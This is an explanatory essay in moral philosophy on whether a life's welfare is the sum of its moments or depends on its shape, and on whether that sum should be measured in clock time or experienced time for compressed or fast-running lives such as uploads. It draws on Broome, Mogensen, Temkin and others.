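# Additive and Shape-of-a-Life Views of Lifetime Welfare, Applied to Lives Lived at Different Speeds

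## Momentary welfare, lifetime welfare and what it means to compress a life

Philosophers use *welfare*, or *well-being*, to mean how well a life goes for the person who lives it. They disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think it is pleasure and the absence of pain, desire theorists think it is getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists think some things, such as friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. Whichever theory is right, there is a further question about how the welfare of a whole life depends on the welfare of its parts. People who hold the additive view think the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its moments, while those who hold a shape view think the order or pattern of good and bad times also matters.

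Human lives all run at about the same speed, so few people in this debate have asked what would happen to a life's value if the whole life took a day. That question, or one close to it, does come up in a small literature on welfare and time. Some writers have fast-living animals or possible digital minds in mind, and others just find the case puzzling.

### Welfare at a time and welfare over a life

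The key words in the definition are "good for". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Similarly, giving money to charity may be morally good, but that doesn't settle whether it is also good for the giver. Welfare can also be negative. A person who is in terrible agony and will remain in it has a life that is worse for them than no life at all.

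*Momentary welfare* is how well someone is doing at a particular time, and *lifetime welfare* is how good their whole life is for them. David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991) starts from ordinary speech, in which someone can be "doing well" just now and can also have a good day, a good year or a good life. Momentary and lifetime welfare can differ, as when a life that is good overall includes some dreadful years. A few philosophers doubt that both notions make sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Bramble, who argued in 2018 that only the whole-life assessment is appropriate, and a reply by Bradley from 2021. The dispute between additive and shape views requires both notions because it is about how lifetime welfare depends on momentary welfare.

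The *welfare profile* of a life is the curve of momentary welfare plotted against time, from the life's start to its end. Suppose a woman lives for 80 years, and zero on the welfare scale marks a time that is neither good nor bad for her. She spends her first twenty years at level 2, the next twenty at 4, the next twenty at 8 and the last twenty at 6. These numbers are only illustrative, since no instrument can measure them. The area under her curve is 20 × (2 + 4 + 8 + 6), or 400 units. A second woman who goes through the same four levels in reverse also gets 400, and anyone who thinks her life is better or worse than the first holds some kind of shape view. Velleman's pair of lives, one improving and one declining, has the same structure.

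The height of the curve is a level, not an amount, much as a speedometer shows speed and not distance. Forgetting this makes very short times look more puzzling than they are. A post on the blog *Philosophy, et cetera* asks whether a nanosecond of life could be worth anything. A nanosecond seems too short for anything significant to happen, yet removing every nanosecond from a life would leave nothing. The post questions whether moments that are each worth nothing could be worth something together, and favors treating a good such as "lasting long enough to matter" as coming in degrees or involving thresholds. If the height of the curve is a level, a nanosecond at level 8 adds a very small amount in the plain case. How small depends on how much living goes on in a nanosecond, which need not be the same for everyone.

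### Clock time and experienced time

*Clock time* is time as measured by an ideal clock that travels with the person. It is well defined even under relativity. Observers in relative motion may disagree about how long a person's headache lasted by their own clocks, but they all agree on what that person's clock would show, as Andreas Mogensen notes in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025).

*Experienced time*, which other writers call subjective time or felt duration, is how much time a person lives through from her own point of view. It differs from a belief about how long something took. Mogensen imagines a person whose pain lasts six minutes but who is convinced before, during and ever after that it lasts no more than five. She still has six minutes of pain, and her mistake makes her no better off. Experienced time also differs from the impression that time is dragging or flying. In an earlier,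 2023 version of the paper, Mogensen points out that time would presumably seem to pass neither quickly nor slowly to a hummingbird, or to a digital copy of a human brain on fast hardware, because each would be perceiving the world as it always does. By the same reasoning, someone whose whole life ran a thousand times faster than normal would not feel rushed.

Philosophers disagree about what experienced time consists in, but a rough standard is enough for the cases here. If two people have exactly the same experiences in the same order, they live through the same amount of experienced time, even if one takes less clock time.

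*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the pace of conscious experience can change. It imagines a warlock who casts a spell that slows every process in your mind, so that people can still talk with you if they are patient. Suppose your conscious experience kept its old pace while the mental functions behind the conversation slowed down. You would then experience talking with a friend before the two of you talked. If the warlock sped you up instead, and your experience again kept its old pace, you would answer your friend before having any experience of the conversation. The thesis treats both results as absurd and concludes that experience must speed up or slow down along with the functions it accompanies.

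The argument rests on an assumption that the author calls modest: when the brain reacts to something or starts an action, the matching conscious experience accompanies it. A critic could reject that, or could say that consciousness depends on some process that nobody can speed up. In reply to the second objection, the author argues that physical limits such as the speed of light would cap how fast a mind could run but would not stop one from running slowly, and one slow mind is enough for experienced time to differ from clock time. It would also be quite a coincidence if human brains already ran at exactly the maximum speed.

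This seems right, but it does not show that enormous speed-ups are possible. The evidence for those comes from hardware. Mogensen cites estimates that electronic circuits can send signals millions of times faster than neurons and can change state billions of times faster than neurons react, so a digital copy of a brain could conceivably live through many lifetimes in a few hours. Whether such a copy would be conscious is a separate question, but for a thought experiment about the worth of a very fast life, we need only suppose that someone lives it.

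### The same life, a trillion times faster

*The Value of Time* (2015), an unsigned blog post, gives the most extreme version. In it, God offers you a choice between two universes before you are born. Your life would go exactly the same way in both, with the same marriage and the same long and significant career, but in one of them everything would happen a trillion times as fast. You would never notice, because your mental faculties would run a trillion times as fast too. An 80-year life would last about 2.5 milliseconds, and one nanosecond would contain nearly seventeen minutes of it.

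The post's author starts from the observation that many of the things theories of welfare count, such as pleasure, happiness and satisfied desire, count for more when they last longer. If "longer" means more clock time, then the fast life is far worse than the slow one, since all the same good experiences last for a tiny fraction of the time. (The arithmetic is just as hard on suffering. A miserable life would become almost harmless.)

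The author admits to divided intuitions about this verdict. On one side, the two lives are indistinguishable from the inside. This does not settle the matter, because things a person never learns of can make her life worse, but the author finds it odd that an undetectable difference in duration should be one of them. Doubling the length of everything would not seem to improve anyone's life, so it is hard to see why shrinking everything should make a life worse. A defender of clock time could reply that doubling would improve our lives without our noticing, though few people will find that easy to believe.

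Someone who accepts this first intuition has to count something other than clock time. The author considers counting mental "quanta", the smallest units of experience, and supposes that the fast and slow lives would contain the same number of them. But experiences do not seem to come in such units, because a stretch of happiness always seems divisible into shorter stretches. Even if physics turned out to have smallest units of time, counting those would not help, because the fast life would contain a trillion times fewer of them. The author thinks it is an open question whether mental quanta exist.

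The author's opposing intuition is that it would be bad for someone's whole life to be "over in the blink of an eye". The author supports this with a choice between an hour of torture and a second of torture during which your mind runs so fast that it seems like an hour. The author suggests it would not be unreasonable to choose the single second to get it over with.

The torture case offers weaker support than it seems to. The victim presumably returns to normal speed afterwards, so she has a reason to want the torture over quickly by the clock, which is that it saves her most of an hour for the life that follows. In God's fast universe, the whole life is fast and no slower period follows it, so the ordinary reasons for wanting a bad episode to be brief by the clock do not obviously apply.

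The author ends by wondering whether two pictures of time lie behind the two intuitions. In the first, time really moves from past to future, so it makes sense to want to be past a pain sooner or to stay with a pleasure longer, however many quanta each contains. In the second, times are like places. Past and future events are as real as present ones, and a brief life loses nothing by being over. The author says only that the second picture makes it "perhaps more plausible" that the fast life is no worse. This caution is justified, because a life can be short even if all times are equally real, and we still have to decide whether to measure its length by the clock or by what the person lives through.

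### Compressed lives, truncated lives and fast minds in a slow world

The trillion-fold case is difficult partly because it resembles other cases that raise different issues. God's fast universe contains a *compressed life*, which has the full content of a normal life but takes less clock time. The person's surroundings speed up with her, so her friends seem to answer as promptly as they would in a normal life, and her career takes up the same share of her life. The *speed factor* of a compressed life is how many times faster it runs than a normal human life. Eighty years is about 29,200 days, so a speed factor of about 29,200 fits an 80-year life into a single day. At that speed, a year takes eighteen minutes and a night's sleep takes about one second. On a graph, compression makes the welfare profile narrower but doesn't change its heights. Each of the four twenty-year stretches in the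 earlier example now lasts six hours, and their welfare levels are still 2, 4, 8 and 6.

If everything in a universe runs faster, every physical clock does too, and a sceptic may ask how the sped-up universe differs from the original. To avoid that distraction, it is easier to picture a compressed life inside a larger world that keeps its usual pace, such as a simulated person in a simulated town on a fast computer, or the recorded life of Mogensen's character Simone, which people replay at various speeds.

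A *truncated life* is short because it contains less. A baby who dies a day after birth lives as long, by the clock, as the compressed life just described, but she never learns to talk, falls in love or grows old. Every known one-day human life has been truncated in this way. This may well affect how people react to the phrase "over in the blink of an eye", which brings to mind lost years and unfinished plans. A compressed life has lost no years in that sense and need not leave any plans unfinished. Someone might still think that brevity by the clock is bad in itself, but they would have to defend that view without appealing to the sadness of early death.

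A fast mind may also live among slower people. Brian Tomasik's *Sentience and clock speed* (2011) quotes an example from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011). An upload, meaning a human mind transferred to a computer, runs a thousand times faster than the original brain and watches the outside world through a camera. The world seems to the upload to have slowed down a thousandfold. If a friend at normal speed takes one minute to reply to a remark, the upload experiences a wait of nearly seventeen hours. Some animals may be in a mild version of this position. Mogensen reports that assassin flies need only 6 to 9 milliseconds to process an image and prepare an action, while human photoreceptors take 30 to 60 milliseconds just to begin signalling the brain.

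The upload's life differs in content from a normal human life. It includes a lot of waiting, and it may be lonely or perhaps very productive. Any of these things could make it better or worse than an ordinary life, but they come from the mismatch in speed between the upload and everyone else, not from speed alone. A compressed life has no such mismatch, so it is the cleaner test of whether speed itself matters to welfare.

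Suppose the woman whose profile runs 2, 4, 8, 6 lives her whole life in a day, together with everyone she knows. To judge how good her life is for her, we have to settle two questions. The first is whether her moments simply add up, or whether it also matters that her best years came late and followed her worst. The second is how long each moment counts as lasting. Her years at level 8 take six hours by the clock, but she experiences them as twenty years. A *time measure* is a rule that says which of those lengths to use, and someone who has decided how moments combine still has to choose a time measure.

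## The additive view: a life is worth the sum of its moments

John Broome (2022), in *How to value a person's life*, calls the additive view "intrapersonal utilitarianism", by analogy with the utilitarian view that social value is the sum of people's welfare. He proposes it as a default until someone gives a good reason to leave it, and admits he knows of few theoretical arguments that settle the matter. Health economists have used a version of it for decades by adding up quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as a fraction of a year in good health.

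### Writing the sum down

Cut a life into n periods, each short enough that welfare stays level within it. Let w₁ be the welfare level in the first period and d₁ the length of that period, and so on for the others. Lifetime welfare W is then

W = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

Welfare usually changes smoothly, so the exact version lets the periods shrink towards zero and replaces the sum with an integral:

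W = ∫ w(t) dm(t)

Here w(t) is the height of the welfare profile at clock time t, m is the time measure, and dm(t) is the amount of time, by that measure, that passes for the person in a tiny interval around t. This amount is dt if the measure is clock time and s(t)dt if it is experienced time, where s(t) is the speed factor at t. A life with a constant speed factor s therefore has an experienced total s times its clock total.

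For an ordinary human life s is 1 and the totals agree, so Broome can speak of goodness "integrated over time" without saying which kind of time he means. The totals differ when the woman whose welfare runs 2, 4, 8, 6 lives her 80 years in a day. Her average level is 5, so by clock time her total is about 0.014 units, the same as two and a half normal days at level 2. By experienced time it is still 400. The additive view doesn't determine which total is the worth of her compressed life until someone picks a time measure.

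The sum also needs a zero point on the welfare scale. Moving the zero changes the totals of equally long lives by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. It can change the ranking of lives that differ in length, because raising every yearly level by 1 adds 80 units to an 80-year life and only 40 to a 40-year one. In *Weighing Lives*, Broome sets zero at the level at which it would be neither better nor worse for you to go on living, as Garrett Cullity (2005) explains in a review of the book.

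Once momentary welfare has a zero point, a life's total can fall even as its moments improve. Campbell Brown's *Better than nothing* (2023) gives the example of a life of constant pain that slowly eases. Each moment is less bad than the one before but still below zero, so the total keeps falling, and on the additive view a shorter life would be better for this person.

### The formal argument for adding

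Economists have an argument for the additive view based on how we rank lives. They consider lives made of the same number of equal periods, and start by assuming that we can rank any two of them, that the ranking is consistent (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C), and that it is continuous, meaning that tiny changes in welfare never make a life jump in the ranking.

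The additive view depends mainly on a condition called separability. The decision-theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. Applied to lives, weak separability means that if two lives differ in only one period, their ranking never depends on the welfare levels they share in the other periods. Strong separability extends this to lives that differ in any number of periods.

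The difference matters for someone who dislikes large jumps in welfare. She ranks 4, 6, 8 above 6, 4, 8 because the first life changes more smoothly. For the same reason, she ranks 6, 4, 2 above 4, 6, 2. Her preference between "4 then 6" and "6 then 4" depends on the third period, so her ranking is not strongly separable. If her dislike of jumps is mild, she still always prefers more welfare in any single period, so she passes the weak test.

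Gerard Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, supplied the theorem. If at least three periods matter, then a ranking that meets all these conditions, including strong separability, has an additive form:

W = f₁(w₁) + f₂(w₂) + … + fₙ(wₙ)

Each f turns the welfare level of one period into that period's contribution. Conversely, any ranking of this form is strongly separable. With only two periods, strong separability is equivalent to weak separability, which is too weak to guarantee this form. For example, someone who ranks lives by the sum of both levels plus the lower of the two always prefers more welfare in either half, but no sum of two functions, one for each half, reproduces her ranking. The economist Terence Gorman later showed that checking each pair of neighboring periods for separability is enough, because if two overlapping groups of periods are separable,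 so are the groups formed by combining or subtracting them.

This still falls short of the additive view, because the functions can differ from period to period. Dale Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, quotes an example from Larry Temkin that shows how much difference this can make. One life has five twenty-year periods at levels 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and a second life goes through the same levels in reverse. The levels sum to 250, so each life has a total of 20 × 250, or 5,000. If the declining life's last period were at level 12 instead of 10, its total would be 5,040 and it would be the better life on the additive view, which Temkin finds hard to believe.

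Suppose someone multiplies the first period's level by 1, the second's by 2, and so on up to 5, then adds the results. The rising life scores 19,000 and the falling one 11,000. This person holds a shape view, but her ranking is still strongly separable, because the weight she gives to a period never depends on what happens in the others. Separability alone therefore does not refute shape views.

*Temporal neutrality* rules her out. Dorsey defines it as the principle that when a good or bad period occurs makes no difference, of itself, to what it contributes to the life. If exchanging the levels of any two periods never changes a life's value, the same function f must apply to every period. The textbook takes another route, using a condition called stationarity, which says that adding the same period to the start of two lives should not change their ranking. Together with separability, this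 yields a single function and a fixed discount factor, which multiplies each period's weight to give the weight of the next. A factor below 1 favors Temkin's declining life, a factor above 1 favors the rising one, and a factor of 1 is neutral.

A neutral sum need not add the welfare levels themselves. It can add a function f of each level. If f is the square root, a life with one period at 1 and one at 9 scores 1 + 3 = 4, while a life with two periods at 5 scores about 4.5, although the levels sum to 10 in both. Order still makes no difference, but a gain in welfare adds more to the score in a bad period than in a good one. Broome makes the same argument about people instead of times in *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*, where a curved function like this one gives prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

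To get the plain sum, we have to assume that f is a straight line, so that an extra unit of welfare for a year adds the same amount to a life whether it lifts the person from 2 to 3 or from 8 to 9. Some people will object to this. Jason Raibley, in *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, compares a life of 1,000 units of pleasure and no pain with one of 1,011 units of pleasure and 10 of pain. The second has a net total one unit higher, but Raibley doubts that it would be irrational to prefer the first. Someone who prefers the first can still add, for example by counting each unit of pain double, which lowers the second life's total to 991.

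We could also make the line straight by definition, using "level 8" to mean a level at which one year is worth as much as two years at level 4. Welfare levels may then not match anything we could measure independently, such as how intense a pleasure is. This definition also doesn't help us choose a time measure, because in any life that runs at a steady speed, two years are twice as long as one by either measure. Debreu's theorem doesn't help with this either, because it starts from a list of periods that someone has already judged equal.

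### How much to trust separability

The argument depends on the claim that times are separable. The textbook's counterexample is someone who enjoys a glass of wine now and then but would not want one every day, so whether wine is good for her today depends on whether she had it yesterday. This poses little threat to the additive view, which adds up levels of welfare rather than the goods that produce them. If yesterday's glass makes today's less enjoyable, the sum already includes that effect as a lower level of welfare today.

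Cullity offers a harder case, that of Nelson Mandela, who was badly off while imprisoned on Robben Island but whose life as a whole seems better for him because he triumphed over that hardship. Broome can reply that when a long effort succeeds, the success may make the earlier activity good for the person at the time. Cullity finds it hard to accept that prison was therefore good for Mandela while he was in it. He also suspects that anyone who replies this way is reasoning backwards, from a judgment about the whole life to the levels of wellbeing that were supposed to explain it.

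Broome does not claim much for separability here. In the 2022 lecture he says there are good arguments for adding welfare across people, but that similar arguments for adding across times are "much less convincing". So the theorem is best read as showing what one has to accept to hold the additive view. Anyone who accepts the theorem's conditions has to add something up, so those who refuse to add can look for the condition they reject.

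Separability within one life is also easy to confuse with a claim about whole populations that Broome rejects. In *The value of living longer*, he compares two histories in which two people are alive at every time, all at the same constant level of wellbeing, but each person in the first history lives twice as long. The histories are identical at every moment, yet the first seems better because people in it live longer. Someone who adds up moments within a life can agree with him, since each long life has twice the total of each short one, but adding up moments within a life doesn't settle how to combine the totals of different lives.

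### Sidgwick's equal concern and Feldman's pleasures

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, gave the classic statement of temporal neutrality: "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". He thought equal concern for all parts of one's conscious life was perhaps the most prominent element in the common idea of pursuing pleasure rationally rather than on impulse. Someone who gives up a large pleasure next year for a small one today, only because today comes first, seems to be making a mistake.

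This supports only part of the additive view, because a person who judged lives by their average level, or by their single best moment, would be just as impartial between early and late. Equal concern for all parts of a life also requires a way to tell when two parts are equal. Imagine a man who lives forty years at normal speed and then lives through another forty in one more day. He can almost ignore the second half of what he experiences if he gives equal weight to equal stretches of clock time, but not if he gives equal weight to equal stretches of experience. Sidgwick's phrase "conscious life" may hint at measuring by experience, but I doubt anyone should rely on it much, since he presumably had only normal lives in mind.

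Fred Feldman, a hedonist, has given the most detailed account of how to add up the value of a life. As Raibley explains, Feldman starts from "basic" states, each of which assigns an exact degree of happiness to one person at one instant, such as Jones being happy to degree +12 at noon on March 25, 2000. Happiness here means attitudinal pleasure, or being pleased about something. A basic state has the same value in every context, and if some context could cancel that value, Feldman concludes that we picked the wrong states as basic. The value of a life is the sum of the values of all the basic states true of the person. This avoids a mistake in some older versions of hedonism, which counted a pleasure once on its own and again as part of a longer stretch of life.

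Feldman gets from instants to a sum by dividing time into very short intervals with no gaps or overlaps. The intervals must be equally long or weighted by length, so his method needs a measure of time just as the integral does. If a person experiences 80 years of life in one clock day, dividing that life by experienced time gives 29,200 times as many intervals as dividing it by clock time.

Ben Bradley, another hedonist, argues that the value of a basic state must depend only on what is in it. Suppose only pleasure is good in itself, but how good a pleasure is depends on whether the person also has knowledge. Then pleasure would not fully account for how well the life goes, so the fundamental good would involve both pleasure and knowledge rather than pleasure alone. Raibley reports a reply from Dorsey and Jens Johansson that seems correct. Bradley's argument allows basic states to be complex,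 and one might consist of wanting something now and getting it ten years later. So even if he is right about basic states, it does not follow that they fit inside moments.

### Adding without atoms

Raibley uses the word *atomism* for a combination of three claims: momentary welfare is more fundamental than the welfare of longer stretches, how well off someone is at a time depends only on what happens at that time, and the value of a whole life can be worked out from its episodes without regard to their order. Feldman and Bradley accept all three, and they also hold that a life's value is the sum of the welfare in its moments. An atomist could still reject the additive view by averaging momentary welfare instead of summing it, since averaging also ignores order.

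An additive view need not be atomist. Dorsey thinks that some of the things that make a life good, such as achieving a long-held aim, span many moments and belong to no single one, but that we can still calculate the value of a life by aggregating. Antti Kauppinen goes further and derives the value of a moment from what it contributes to the whole life. Raibley points out that moments valued in this way may sum to the value of the life, but the sum then doesn't explain why the life has that value. Velleman, by contrast, assesses welfare at a moment independently of the rest of the life and denies that lifetime welfare is the sum of momentary welfare.

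These distinctions matter in practice. Anders Herlitz argues against a proposal to give priority in health care to people with the fewest lifetime QALYs. He identifies additivity, atomism and separability between times as distinct assumptions behind the proposal, and finds them implausible.

Raibley (2012), in *Welfare over Time and the Case for Holism*, observes that most theories based on desires or aims are additive like hedonism, but add up satisfied desires or achieved aims instead of pleasures. He objects that they rate a life of incoherent plans and rapidly changing projects surprisingly highly, because each small success counts in full even if the successes are unrelated. A defender could answer that people who keep changing course usually achieve less, so their totals are already lower. That is often true, but it does not answer the objection in the rare case of someone who drops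 project after project and still has a high total.

### Haydn and the oyster

A different objection concerns length. The Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, in *The Nature of Existence* (1927), imagined a creature like an oyster, with very little consciousness and a slight surplus of pleasure over pain. He concluded that its life, if long enough, would be worth more than any human life of limited length, however excellent. He expected some moralists to find this conclusion repugnant but saw no reason to think they would be right.

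In his 1997 book on Mill's utilitarianism, Roger Crisp asks readers to imagine being a soul waiting for a life on earth. The soul can have either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who was successful and cheerful and lived to 77, or the life of an oyster, whose only pleasure is like floating very drunk in a warm bath. The oyster's life can be as long as the soul likes. Most people would choose Haydn's life, however long the oyster's could be.

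On the additive view, a long enough oyster life is better than Haydn's. If Haydn's welfare is at level 80 for 77 years, his total is 6,160. The oyster, at level 0.01, reaches that total after 616,000 years and exceeds it from then on. Different numbers would change only how long this takes, because any positive level, multiplied by enough time, exceeds any fixed total. Brown calls this the intrapersonal version of Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population with excellent lives.

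One additive reply, McTaggart's own, is to accept the result and distrust the reaction. In *Weighing lives*, Broome (2004) argues that nobody's intuitions about very large numbers deserve trust, just as someone used to judging logs by eye would wrongly think a suspension bridge's cables too thin. He is writing about billions of people, but the same point applies to 616,000 years of mild pleasure. Still, many people who choose Haydn would say that they are not estimating a total. They think the oyster's life lacks something that more of the same could never supply, and a warning about large numbers does not obviously answer that objection.

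Another reply is to subtract a fixed amount for every year lived. Brown considers a critical level of this kind, on which a year improves a life only if its welfare exceeds the deduction. With a deduction of 1, the oyster's total falls by 0.99 units a year and never reaches Haydn's. But the same rule means that a hundred extra years at level 0.5 lower a life's total by 50 units, while one extra year of suffering at level −10 lowers it by only 11, so adding the year of suffering would be better than adding the century of mild pleasure. The original problem also remains, since a creature at level 1.01 would still eventually overtake Haydn.

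Averaging would keep Haydn ahead, but Brown thinks this doesn't justify giving up addition. On an averaging view, someone who has forty years at level 9 followed by forty at level 8 would have done better to die at forty. Prolonging a miserable life would also improve it if the added years were slightly less miserable than the earlier ones.

A follower of Mill could instead keep two totals, one for higher pleasures such as Haydn's music and one for lower pleasures, and use the second only to break ties in the first. This preserves separability and neutrality but abandons continuity, so there is no longer a single integral. It also means that one more minute of higher pleasure outweighs a million years of the lower kind, and that a sharp line must separate higher from lower somewhere in a gradual series of slightly duller pleasures. Temkin (2008), in *Aggregation within lives*, takes such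 cases as a reason to stop treating addition as a complete account of a life's value. He argues that principles opposed to adding, which many people accept when benefits go to different people, sometimes also apply within one life.

How serious a problem the oyster case is for the additive view depends on how time is measured. If we measure experienced time, the oyster needs 616,000 experienced years to match Haydn, however fast they pass, but if we measure clock time, the number of years it needs depends on how fast Haydn lives. Suppose he lives his whole life in a day. His total by clock time is then 80 units, which an oyster living at normal speed matches in 8,000 days, or about 22 years. An additive theorist who measures by the clock therefore has to say that 23 years of drunken floating are better than Haydn's whole life. She could reply that our intuitions about very fast lives are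 no more reliable than our intuitions about very large numbers. But she can't use Broome's warning about large numbers as it stands, because 23 years is a length of time people understand.

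## Clock time or experienced time as the measure of the sum

Take a normal life that lasts T years, with welfare level w(u) at age u. Someone who lives the same life at speed factor s dies after T/s years by the clock. At clock time t she has reached the stage that the normal person reaches at age st, so her welfare level is w(st). If we add up her welfare by clock time, her total is

∫ w(st) dt = (1/s) ∫ w(u) du

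where the left-hand integral runs from 0 to T/s and the right-hand one from 0 to T. So by clock time the life's worth shrinks in proportion to its speed. By experienced time each dt counts as s dt, which cancels the 1/s, and the life keeps its full worth.

The woman whose welfare runs 2, 4, 8, 6 has a total of 400 at normal speed. If she lives all 80 years in a single clock year, her total by clock time is 5. A child who lives at normal speed, stays at level 2 and dies at the age of three has a total of 6. An additive theorist who measures by clock time therefore has to say that the child's life is better than the woman's, even though she grew up and grew old and the child did neither. By experienced time, the woman's total is 400 and the child's is 6.

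The two measures also give different results for single episodes. In *Subjective Duration*, Geoffrey Lee (2013) describes a choice between two sessions of pain. Both last an hour by the clock at the same constant intensity, but just before one of them someone doubles the speed of your brain, so that it will be like two ordinary hours of pain. Lee thinks the commonsense choice is the session at normal speed. His example isolates experienced time better than the hour of torture squeezed into a second, because both sessions take equally long by the clock. Similarly, a patient facing an hour of surgery without anesthetic might ask her doctor to slow her brain tenfold, so that it is like only six ordinary minutes of pain. If clock time is the right measure and the pain is just as intense, she gains nothing.

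### Counting speed only once

Someone who measures by experienced time can write the sum in two ways. She can keep the welfare levels as they are and stretch the time, which gives w × (s dt). Or she can keep clock time and say that a fast mind gets more welfare per clock hour, which gives (w × s) dt. The totals are identical, but doing both would be a mistake because it counts the mind's speed twice.

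Suppose a mind with a speed factor of 1,000 spends one clock hour at welfare level 8. It experiences 1,000 hours, so its total is 8,000 level-hours. Raising its level to 8,000 because it is fast, and then also crediting it with 1,000 hours, counts its speed twice and gives 8 million. The mistake is easy to make because "welfare per hour" can mean welfare per clock hour or per experienced hour.

Devin Kalish's thesis *The Subject in Subjective Time*, posted in September 2024, draws a useful comparison with water flowing through a pipe. To find how much water has passed through, we multiply the pipe's cross-section by the water's speed and add up over time. We could describe the result as a faster flow or a longer column of water, but either way we multiply by the speed only once.

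Speed might also make feelings more intense, and counting that added intensity would not be double counting. Mogensen suggests, as pure conjecture, that a mind with finer temporal resolution might feel brief spikes of pain that a coarser mind averages out. This would matter if, as some philosophers think, the badness of pain grows faster than its intensity. If badness were the square of intensity, a pain that alternated evenly between 2 and 8 would have an average badness of 34, while a steady pain at 5 would have a badness of 25. However, a compressed life has the same feelings as the normal one, spikes included, so its speed can affect the sum only through the time measure.

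### Replaying Simone's life

Mogensen argues against the idea that longer pains are worse because of their felt duration. He thinks the strongest support for this idea comes from a thought experiment about a woman called Simone. From her birth to her death, tiny probes throughout her nervous system record all her neural activity, down to the molecules. Other people then use the recordings to simulate her whole life on a computer. Mogensen assumes for the sake of argument that consciousness does not depend on what a mind is made of, so each simulation creates a new person who has exactly Simone's experiences. Some simulations take decades, and others take less than an hour.

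He limits the question to what he calls the *phenomenal component* of lifetime welfare, the part that depends only on how the person's experiences feel. The argument for experienced time then goes like this:

1. Every run goes through the same processing, so every copy has the same experiences in the same order.
2. The lives therefore feel exactly alike from the inside.
3. Experiences that are indistinguishable from the inside contribute equally to the phenomenal component.
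4. So the phenomenal component is the same for Simone and for every copy.
5. The clock time that the experiences fill varies enormously between runs, while their felt duration does not.
6. So the best explanation of step 4 is that felt duration, and not clock time, determines how much an experience counts.

Mogensen would grant the last step if step 4 were established, but he denies that we have good reason to believe step 4.

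A blog post, Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020), makes a shorter argument of the same kind. It compares five minutes of pain with ten minutes of the same pain during which time seems to pass twice as fast. The post argues that these pains are equally bad because experiences that feel exactly the same have the same intrinsic value. It also tries to explain away the feeling that the ten-minute pain must be worse. We can describe that pain as ten one-minute pains, which sounds like more pain, but more pain is worse only if everything else is equal, and here time seems to pass at a different rate. This reply shows that the clock theorist hasn't proved her case, but the positive argument depends on the same principle as step 3 and is open to the same objections.

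Even if the Simone argument succeeds, it applies to only part of what many people count as welfare. Kalish points out that compressing a life does not change how many achievements and satisfied desires it contains, so a theory that simply counts them needs no measure of time. In a forum discussion of Mogensen's paper, a commenter named Michael imagines two people with the same preferences who live nearly identical lives over the same clock time, but one experiences everything at twice the rate. Both want to marry, to have children and for there to be less suffering in the world. Michael doubts that the faster person's wishes matter twice as much. The choice between clock time and experienced time therefore matters most to hedonists, and to others insofar as they count pleasure and pain.

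### Which moments correspond

Mogensen's main objection is to the phrase "indistinguishable from the inside". Someone could be in pain for one minute but have false memories of having been in pain for the previous five. At the end, she can't tell her experience from six minutes of pain, yet hers is clearly less bad. The two experiences are alike only in their final minute. Two experiences are indistinguishable only if, at every point, the subject cannot tell from how things feel to her then that her experience differs from the other one at the same point.

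But this depends on which points in the two lives count as the same. If we pair moments by the clock, Simone and her copies are easy to tell apart. Suppose Simone lives for 80 years and a copy's life takes an hour. Ten minutes after the start, Simone is a newborn baby and the copy is a thirteen-year-old. If we pair moments by how much each person has lived through, the lives match perfectly, but we have assumed that experienced time is the right way to line them up. Mogensen admits that pairing by the clock would beg the question in favor of clock time, but he thinks that pairing by experienced time begs it just as much in favor of experienced time.

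A defender of experienced time could try to avoid choosing by saying that two experiences are indistinguishable if there is *some* way of pairing their moments, one to one, so that the subject could never tell the paired moments apart. Simone and her copies pass this test, which uses neither kind of time.

Mogensen replies with a counterexample. A mind comes into existence, feels pain of a constant intensity for one second, and then stops existing. It has no memory beyond the few milliseconds needed to perceive a present moment, so every instant of its life feels exactly like every other. Now suppose the same mind has the same pain for two seconds instead. We can pair each instant t of the one-second pain with the instant

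f(t) = 2t

of the two-second pain. The start goes with the start, the half-second mark with the one-second mark, and the end with the end, and no instant is left out. Since the paired instants always feel the same, the test counts the two pains as indistinguishable. If indistinguishable experiences were equally good or bad, the longer pain would be no worse than the shorter one. Mogensen finds this incredible, and most people will agree with him.

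Lee uses almost the same pairing for a different purpose. He matches each moment t of a five-minute pain with moment 3t of a fifteen-minute pain of the same constant intensity. He holds that we do not feel clock duration, and that the two pains therefore do not differ in what they are like in themselves. He admits this conclusion is strange, but he would rather accept it than give up his account of how experience is organized in time.

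### Minds as computations

Another argument for step 4 starts from the theory that the mind is a computation. The Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, specifies a sequence of states and the rules for moving between them, but not how long the machine spends in each state. If a mind is only a computation of this kind, the time it takes to run should be irrelevant to what the mind is like, and so to the phenomenal component of its welfare.

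Mogensen thinks this argument mistakes an omission in the model for a fact about minds. Critics of computational theories have long complained that thinking happens in real time but Turing's model leaves time out. Defenders usually answer that we can add timing to the model, for example by specifying how long a brain takes to perform each operation. They don't usually claim that timing is unreal or unimportant. Conscious experience also takes time, so a model of it that leaves time out is presumably incomplete.

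Michael argues on the forum that we can do without the computational theory. Suppose two identical brains go through the same physical events, except that in one of them every signal travels twice as fast and every gap between firings is half as long. Michael thinks any plausible theory should give the two brains' experiences the same hedonic value. Mogensen answers that if this judgment rests on a model of the mind that leaves out time, the same objection applies, whether or not anyone calls the model a computation. He adds that he was only rebutting one argument for the judgment, not showing that it is false. When Michael asks what a timeless model would fail to explain, Mogensen says only that it would leave out the fact that experience unfolds in time, and he agrees that we may doubt whether this matters ethically. The exchange therefore gives no reason to abandon the judgment that the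 two brains are equally well off, but people who don't already find it obvious still need an argument for it.

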